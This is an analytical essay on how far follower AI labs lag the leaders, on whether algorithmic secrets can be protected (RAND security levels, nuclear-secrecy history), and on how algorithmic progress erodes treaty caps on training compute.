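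Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, gave an early indication of how hard that jump is to follow. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The assessment doesn't convert these results into a lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the weakness.

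Tests with a maximum score can also make a gap seem to close. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test could hardly have shown a large difference between them. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out the general case. Suppose a leader's effective compute grows by a factor b every year and a follower's by a smaller factor a, starting from the same amount C₀. If P(C) is the score that effective compute C achieves, and P can't exceed some maximum, then

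P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows.

The scores converge even though the leader's advantage in effective compute keeps growing. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may last forever. Gaining the last few points on a test can also take a great deal of compute. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one well-known scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute.

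Measuring the gap in months avoids part of this problem, because rescaling a test doesn't change the dates on which models reached a given score. But once leader and follower both score near 100%, there are no further dates to compare.

### Better methods or more computing power?

A follower may lag because it doesn't know the leader's methods or because it has fewer chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes statistically. The three MIT researchers collected the training compute of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, together with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

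ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, corrected for guessing. Ten times the compute adds 0.789, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and would take a model from 50% to 69%. The period effect is how much developers in general had gained by a certain date without using more compute. The developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call the "secret sauce", is how much better a company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute and release period. The model effect is whatever remains.

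To express an effect as a saving in compute, they calculate

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789).

The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692, so developers in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to reach the same score. The effect for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is slightly larger at 0.702, so on these estimates the whole shared gain had occurred by the middle of 2024.

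Nvidia and Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Models from the same company also differ. With the effects of company and period removed, models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Companies evidently can't reproduce their best results at will, although errors in the data also contribute to this remaining difference.

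Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, the identity of the developer explains 14%, and shared progress explains a few percent. Nearly half remains unexplained. The study's best-known result, that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from breaking down the scores of individual top models. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last.

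| Change from Llama 2 (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute, about 5,000-fold | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

The growth in compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. Methods matter more for small, cheap models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally.

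If that is right, a leaked method would do more to help a rival make cheaper models than to help it take the lead. But the evidence about frontier models is weaker than the percentages suggest, mainly because the study depends on uncertain compute figures.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.5. The study takes its figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from estimates on LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model from xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth as much. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too high, the study attributes too much to compute. An overestimate would also help explain the large negative model effect, which makes GPT-4.5 look surprisingly inefficient for an OpenAI model.

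To address this weakness, the researchers repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. DeepSeek's V3 then became the top model, and compute was still the largest contributor. But they put V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI puts it at 3.3 × 10²⁴, almost 20 times less. This is probably because they multiplied the number of training tokens by all of the model's parameters, and V3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same coefficient, compute would explain about 0.5 of the total rise of 1.8 since Llama 2, instead of the 1.5 reported in the study. Refitting the equation with corrected data would change the coefficient too, so 0.5 isn't a new estimate, but the repeated analysis offers little support for the 80 to 90%. The same error would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

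The developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically significant. OpenAI's central estimate corresponds to a factor of about 10, but its standard error is so large that a rough 95% range runs from 0.2 to more than 500. The study therefore doesn't show how much secret methods help the companies whose secrets a rival would most want.

The developer effect that Mertens and colleagues measure includes the benefit of good datasets and teacher models, so a large effect doesn't have to come from a secret method. Their compute figures cover only a model's own training, not the compute used for its teacher, so a company that distils a small model from a big one looks extremely efficient.

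The results also vary with the benchmark. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11-fold and the spread among models with the same developer and period was 186-fold. The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the researchers had no figures for how much compute these models use while answering. When they added these models, performance at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so the study covers little of the period in which most developers adopted reasoning.

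### What a lag reveals about methods

A simple calculation shows why a lag can't by itself reveal how fast methods spread. Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, and the leader's grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from more compute and threefold from better methods, as in the estimates that RAND cited. If the leader has k times the follower's compute, and the follower's methods are d years out of date, then the follower's effective compute is smaller by a factor of k × 3ᵈ. The lag is the time the leader took to grow by that factor:

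lag in years = (ln k + d × ln 3) ÷ ln 15.

Very different situations produce a lag of about seven months:

| Leader's advantage in compute | Age of the follower's methods |
|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| Threefold | 5 months |
| Fivefold | Fully up to date |

A treaty negotiator would draw opposite conclusions from the top and bottom rows, because the leader is keeping its secrets well in the top row and has already lost them in the bottom row. The growth rates are rough, but more accurate ones wouldn't show which row is right, since one measured lag can't determine two unknowns.

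Compute estimates narrow the possibilities. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With a tenfold compute disadvantage, the formula gives a lag of ten months even for a follower with fully up-to-date methods. Yet CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only about six months behind. Z.ai may have good methods of its own, or it may have saved compute through distillation or put a larger share of its chips into one model. Total spending is also a poor guide to the size of a training run, because companies with many customers need a lot of chips to serve them.

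CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-5, which is speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By these estimates, DeepSeek reached about the same level with about a seventh of the compute. A threefold yearly improvement in methods would account for a factor of about 2.2 over that time. The remaining factor of three could come from distillation, DeepSeek's own ideas and errors in the estimates. DeepSeek's lag seems more likely to come mainly from a shortage of compute than from a lack of methods.

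Other evidence also points to chips. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend processors, which delayed the model's release considerably, and eventually went back to Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Any months V4 lost this way count towards its capability lag, although they have nothing to do with whether DeepSeek knew OpenAI's methods.

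Knowing the compute still wouldn't show where a follower got its methods. The four-month gap between o1-preview and R1 would look the same on a chart whether DeepSeek had stolen OpenAI's training method, distilled o1's answers or worked out the method itself. DeepSeek had at least part of the method before o1-preview was released, because it published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, in February 2024. To find out how methods spread, researchers would have to compare when each laboratory began using a given method, which companies rarely disclose.

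A short lag shows that the leader's secrecy did not stop followers from soon finding some way to match its capability. The leader's method may still be valuable, though, because a follower may have reached the same score by spending more on chips.

All these figures also leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Followers can also hold models back, but Epoch AI expects the omission to make the gap look smaller than it is. If a company uses a method only in unreleased models, the published lags don't reflect any lead the method gives it.

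## What it takes to keep an algorithm secret

A method is much harder to keep secret than a weight file. A company can keep the file on a few servers and monitor every connection to them, but the people who use a method have to read, discuss and remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a laboratory would have to do to protect such a method from increasingly capable thieves.

### Five levels of security

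The RAND study describes five security levels for insights, one for each level of adversary its specialists considered. Each security level includes the measures of all the levels below it.

| Level | Adversary | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Encryption, two-step login, software that detects intruders |
| 2 | A capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff, security training |
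| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Formal compartments with code names, no personal devices or removable drives, software that flags unusual behaviour by staff |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the help of a state | Networks cut off from the internet, separate encryption for each compartment, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
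| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, $1 billion and a leading state's best tools | Physically separate facilities, security-cleared staff who each work in one compartment, no remote work |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers already meet the first two levels, which are ordinary good practice. Level 3 makes work noticeably harder, but defence contractors already work under similar conditions.

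Levels 4 and 5 would make an AI laboratory a very different place to work. At level 4, guards may search bags and clothing at the exit. Researchers tell the security team about relationships that could expose them to pressure, and reviewers read their papers, blog posts and social media profiles before publication. Staff in sensitive jobs have to take holidays, partly so that a stand-in may notice something wrong. They can't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. The laboratory may also give different people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

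At level 5, researchers may discuss their work only inside approved buildings. The laboratory may bar some of them from travelling to certain places and require them to live on site. Only people with security clearance from one particular government can see the most sensitive insights. That last rule would hurt American laboratories, which have gained a great deal from foreign researchers who came and stayed. Even with these measures, RAND says in its study only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states, a weaker phrase than the "can likely" it uses for the other four levels.

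A laboratory would probably need government help to reach level 5, and arranging the buildings and clearances could take years. Many of today's methods will be obsolete by then, so a laboratory that starts now would mostly be protecting methods it hasn't invented yet.

### What compartments protect

From level 2 upwards, the main tool is compartmentalisation. The laboratory divides its secrets into groups and lets each employee see only what their job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented laboratory where one team has found a training recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, on another team, chooses training data and needs to know how much the saving depends on the data.

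At level 1, an employee who wants another team's recipe can log in and read all of it. So can anyone with a stolen employee password. At level 2, her manager asks the other team, whose leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, the recipe has a code name, and somebody cleared to see it writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. A monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. At level 4, two people must approve her request, and her copy carries a marker that would identify it if it leaked.

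At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through an administrative office to a secure building, where two researchers write an answer and a security officer checks it. Two people then hand over the answer on a storage device at an agreed place.

Dr Chen gets an answer to her question, but she can't browse the recipe and notice something nobody had thought to ask about. According to the RAND study, AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes it particularly hard to confine each researcher to one compartment.

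Compartments also work better for a large collection of secrets than for a single idea. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of getting into each of five compartments, and the attempts are independent:

chance of getting into all five = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

chance of getting into at least one = 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

A rival will probably fail to obtain the complete training pipeline but will probably succeed in obtaining at least one good idea. The 50% figure is hypothetical, but the difference between these two goals matters because some of the most valuable insights are short enough to fit entirely within one compartment.

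The specialists whom RAND consulted agreed that compartments are essential, but they disagreed about the stricter measures. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The specialists generally accepted that the threat was real and that the stricter measures would slow research considerably, but they differed over whether a given company's secrets justified this. The study doesn't estimate how much the measures would slow research, so whether they are justified remains a matter of judgement.

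### Why a slow connection protects only large files

A laboratory can make a weight file hard to steal by limiting how fast data may leave its servers:

time to copy = size of the file ÷ permitted rate.

If copying is limited to one megabit (10⁶ bits) a second, a one-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days, to copy, so the security team has three months to notice. A page of 2,500 characters is about 20,000 bits and takes a fiftieth of a second. Even a training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, takes 16 seconds.

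A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. The file is 400 million times as large as the page, so a limit that delayed the page by a day would delay the file by about 1.1 million years. That limit would also let the whole laboratory send out only one page a day, and an employee could still memorise the page and walk out.

An overheard conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal an algorithmic insight, but it is at most a step towards the larger break-in needed to steal a model's weights.

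### How long nuclear secrets lasted

The United States has tried to keep nuclear weapon designs secret since the Second World War, with laws much harsher than anything an AI company can use against its staff.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and explained fission and the nuclear chain reaction. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, wrote in his foreword to the *Smyth Report* (1945) that military security prevented a full account, but that there was no reason to withhold the basic science. Anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth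 Report*, describes this as a delicate game between openness and secrecy. AI laboratories took roughly the same approach for years, publishing the science while protecting the engineering.

Congress made the secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category called "restricted data". During debate on the bill, the House of Representatives added FBI investigations for every employee with access to such data and raised the penalty for misuse or espionage to death or life imprisonment. Both changes remained in the final law, according to the chronology in *Liminal 1946* (2013).

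In 1964, government scientists tested how much protection this secrecy gave. The Livermore laboratory in California recruited two young physicists, and later a third, who knew nothing about weapons design. Using public information and computers, they had to produce "a credible weapon design", according to project papers quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know whether yet another country could get the bomb. The experiment's 1967 report concluded that there were essentially no secrets left in designing one, according to *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012).

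The physicists produced a design on paper, far from a working weapon. Outsiders also can't judge how good it was. When the government partly declassified the report in 1995, it removed the conclusions about whether the design was workable and the whole list of publications the physicists had read, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's ...* (2003).

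In 1979 the U.S. government went to court to protect a more difficult secret, the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked it out from public sources and interviews, and The Progressive, a small magazine, planned to print his article. In March a federal judge forbade publication. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher that described much the same idea. The government then dropped the case, and The Progressive published the article.

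American scientists found the key idea behind the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and it stayed out of the press for about 28 years. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same general type in November 1955, three years after the first American test. Historians still argue about how much Soviet scientists learned from American work and how much they discovered themselves. AI secrets may well follow the same pattern, in which a state's main rival learns or rediscovers a secret long before the public does.

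### Tacit knowledge, uranium and chips

Even a country that learns how a nuclear bomb works has trouble building one. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw on the history of these weapons and designers' recollections to argue that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. If every designer stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to reinvent much of the bomb, even if they had the old documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the world could, in that qualified sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

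According to an article in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, at first expected trouble making enough plutonium or enriched uranium, but little trouble turning it into a weapon. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

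Tacit knowledge probably slows copying less in AI than in nuclear weapons, because software is much quicker to test. An engineer who has stolen or guessed a training method can try it on a small model, sometimes within hours, and correct a mistake the same day. If he also has the code, it contains many details that a bomb designer would have had to learn from a colleague. The method may still fail at full scale, where each attempt is slow and expensive and experience with large runs becomes valuable.

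Unlike an AI method, a bomb programme also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists these materials first among its requirements, followed by scientists, processing plants, money and a test site. The National Security Archive called access to them the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and it remained a barrier when the design was no longer much of a secret.

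Scarce chips are a similar barrier, since a developer without enough of them can't make full use of a stolen method. But companies sell AI chips and rent them out by the hour, and a better method reduces the number a developer needs. Chips therefore offer less protection than uranium does once a secret has leaked.

In one respect, an AI laboratory has an easier task than a nuclear weapons programme, because it doesn't have to keep its secrets for as long. A training method may be obsolete in a year or two, while a bomb design from the 1950s would still be useful to a new nuclear state because the physics doesn't go out of date.

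### Is tighter secrecy worth the cost?

Some people want more secrecy to keep dangerous methods away from criminals and terrorists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development. It argues that governments and developers may have to restrict what researchers publish, because a good enough method lets people train a powerful model with fewer resources. It also says that the security of methods is probably more neglected than that of model weights.

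Others want secrecy to protect a national lead. Barnett and Scher describe a possible American government project to reach advanced AI first, based on ideas from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries and keep its results from terrorists. Barnett and Scher consider the plan unacceptably dangerous, although they also want to guard methods.

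A rough calculation gives an idea of what a secret is worth. If a leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier estimates, then a method that doubles efficiency adds

ln 2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years,

or about three months, to its lead for as long as nobody else has an equally good method. Now suppose that strict security slows the laboratory's own progress in methods by a fifth. Its yearly gain from better methods falls from 3 to 3^0.8, or about 2.4. Against a rival that keeps its old pace, this costs

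0.2 × ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.08 years,

or about one month of lead every year. After three years the laboratory has lost what it gained by keeping that one method secret. The slowdown of a fifth is only an assumption, but it shows why strict security makes more sense for a few exceptional methods than for everything a laboratory knows.

Strict rules could also do harm outside the laboratory. Excessive requirements could limit innovation, burden small firms and weaken American competitiveness, according to a separate RAND study of security regulation in seven American settings, including the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.

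Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a model is safe. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation. It proposes agreed tiers of access. An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send questions and read the answers, while one with "white-box" access can study the model's internal workings. Black-box tests reveal little about how the developer trained the model, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse them. White-box access is riskier because the weights can reveal part of the method.

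Concealment can also frighten a rival, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in a collection of papers on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety.

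Karl Mueller, another contributor, observes that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A state that fears an attack on its AI projects can hide them, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. It can also try to reassure its rival by being open, but doing more of either makes the other harder.

Barnett and Scher find a similar tension in a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Security would have to be strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress.

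These objections apply more to hiding what a model can do than to hiding how its developer trained it. Kreps's frightened government mainly needs to know how capable its rival's models are. A laboratory could publish honest test results and still keep its training methods secret, although a suspicious rival might not believe that the results came from the laboratory's best model.

### What laboratories and governments do now

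Barnett and Scher write that AI developers increasingly leave their insights unpublished for commercial reasons, but they don't quantify the trend. Practice also varies. DeepSeek, for example, published GRPO.

The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading companies' security at roughly level 3 on RAND's earlier scale for model weights. That level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, but not strong states. If this is right, the companies' methods are probably no safer than their weights, since methods are harder to protect.

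China's government has tried to limit what its researchers reveal abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might disclose confidential information. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on technology exports.

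American export law can treat a company as exporting controlled technology if it shows or describes that technology to a foreign national inside the United States, but the law generally exempts published information and basic research. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled items. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. Although the rule was unusually broad, it did not name training methods, which are much harder to define in a regulation than weights.

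### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that carry out AI research could change who knows a laboratory's secrets. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about such systems in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release.

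The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a company wouldn't want to speed up its competitors' research. Another, given in ten, was the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers can't also run experiments. The risk that others would copy the model's abilities, for instance by distillation, came up in six. Investors and the need for revenue came up in ten interviews as reasons not to expect secrecy. In three, researchers doubted that secrecy could last, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries.

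These opinions came from volunteers among the 182 people invited, and most of the researchers could not know what companies would decide. But their reasons suggest that AI-run research would at least keep methods from the public for longer. Outsiders cannot distil a model's answers or study it as a product if it stays inside the company.

Automation could also reduce the number of people who know a method. If AI systems design and run the experiments, a laboratory might need only a few employees who understand the results. Spies would have fewer people to bribe or deceive, and competitors would have fewer to hire.

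AI systems used for research would then hold a great deal of sensitive information, because they are most useful when they can draw on everything the laboratory has learned. Compartments are meant to prevent that kind of access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools could already reveal compartmentalised information to staff who aren't authorised to see it. Level 2 of their framework therefore restricts the use of secret insights as training data.

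Theft would probably also become more rewarding if AI systems could do AI research. The weights of such a system would give a thief a usable model and, with enough chips to run experiments, a way to produce new methods. The weights might also contain much of the tacit knowledge that now leaves a developer only when an employee does.

The laboratory could protect the research system with slow connections and locked servers, because its weight file is large. It couldn't protect the system's discoveries this way, because many of them would fit on a page. Faster research might make each discovery obsolete sooner and so less valuable to steal. The research system itself would then be the better target for a rival state.

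## How better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power

Governments worried about dangerous AI systems would ideally judge each system by what it can do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a developer might need international approval for a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. But they think researchers understand AI safety too poorly for this to be practical yet, so they study a limit on training compute instead.

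Training compute is easier to limit because AI chips come through a narrow supply chain, so inspectors can follow them from the factory to the data centre and count them. A data centre could then account for its chips' working hours and show that too few hours are left over to hide a forbidden run. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, adds that a large run can leave evidence before the model is finished, which would give other states time to object. But in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), he warns that training compute won't remain a good stand-in for capability, partly because algorithms keep improving.

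### What happens to a fixed cap

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under a third of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for V3. If a developer uses training compute C, then t years after the treaty is signed

effective compute = C × A(t), where A(t) = gᵗ.

A(t) is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to the day of signing, and g is the yearly gain. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap at the same rate:

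cap after t years = 10²⁴ ÷ gᵗ.

Published estimates of g include 3, 6, 16 and 60. After two years, they give very different results:

| Yearly gain | Gain over two years | Effective compute of a run at the original cap | Cap that would hold capability constant | Chips needed to reach the lowered cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 110 for 30 days |
| 6× | 36× | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | About 27 for 30 days |
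| 16× | 256× | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | About 4 for 30 days |
| 60× | 3,600× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1 for 8 days |

The last column assumes that a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, a run at the original cap takes roughly 1,000 chips for a month. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a cluster of that size but almost no chance of finding a single chip used for eight days.

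The calculation also shows how much time a fixed cap buys. If the parties want to prevent a model that would take 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods known at signing, they have a hundredfold margin. It lasts

ln 100 ÷ ln g years,

which is a little over four years at a threefold yearly gain, two and a half years at sixfold, 20 months at 16-fold and less than 14 months at 60-fold.

### Where the rates come from

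The threefold rate is based on past progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold a year. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Progress in image recognition had been slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a 44-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. According to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

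The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then used the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

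e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

This figure depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The rate is fourfold for Llama 2 alone and 20-fold for Llama 3.1 alone, and the uncertainty ranges from no improvement to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues looked instead at the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

They also estimated progress more directly, by looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they consider them quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, algorithms would improve 240-million-fold a year.

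The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the direct approach. The researcher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a widely used index of benchmarks. For each level of capability, the researcher picked out every model that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line gives a 16-fold yearly saving in compute. An average weighted toward the levels the researcher trusted most gives 57-fold, rounded to 60. The individual lines range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The researcher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 200-fold.

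Readers of the full post objected that training towards the tests, which also distorts measured capability lags, may inflate the newer models' scores. They also objected that comparing only training compute leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer. One critic suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently. The researcher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress, but still expected the researcher's method to overstate it.

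The MIRI researcher and the critic also made checkable forecasts. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The researcher predicted that a year later some developer would have matched that model with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, which is still a thirteenfold saving. The date has passed, but there seems to be no published check of either forecast.

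Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Either source of improvement weakens a compute cap, because both let a developer do more within the limit.

### Why catch-up progress matters most

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the largest training runs to date. Developers who obey it will therefore mostly be trying to reach known levels of capability with less compute, which is what catch-up progress measures. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it concerns how much further the leaders' best methods take them at a scale nobody has tried. It would matter more for a cap set at or above today's largest runs.

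Negotiators of a low cap on computing power should therefore expect it to weaken faster than the historical threefold rate implies. The two MIRI figures measure the right thing, but so roughly that basing a treaty on either would be unwise.

The treaty itself could also slow catch-up progress. One reader of the MIRI post pointed out that the consequences for governance are less serious if small models are cheap only because they learn from a large one that somebody has already paid for. If every state stopped making larger models, small ones would eventually have no better models to learn from. But existing large models would remain, and nobody can recall those with open weights. Capped developers could probably keep catching up quickly until they approached the best model they could still learn from.

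AI capability would keep rising even if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year on their capability scale (range 0.1 to 0.5), while the most capable models have been gaining 0.55 points a year from methods and compute together. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart, so on the central estimate, a developer whose compute was frozen at GPT-4's level would need about three and a half years to match GPT-5.

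### Do small runs gain less?

The calculation of the falling cap treats A(t) as the same for every developer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gain depends on how much compute a developer uses. They trained small language models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to predict text equally well. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 at small scale. With other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was still under 100-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

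Most of the difference seems to come from scale. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as the models had to predict text more accurately. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, it reaches 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, which gives

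352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be just 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with a lot of compute have benefited much more from new algorithms than small developers have. The large-scale figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated far beyond their biggest model, which had 29 million parameters.

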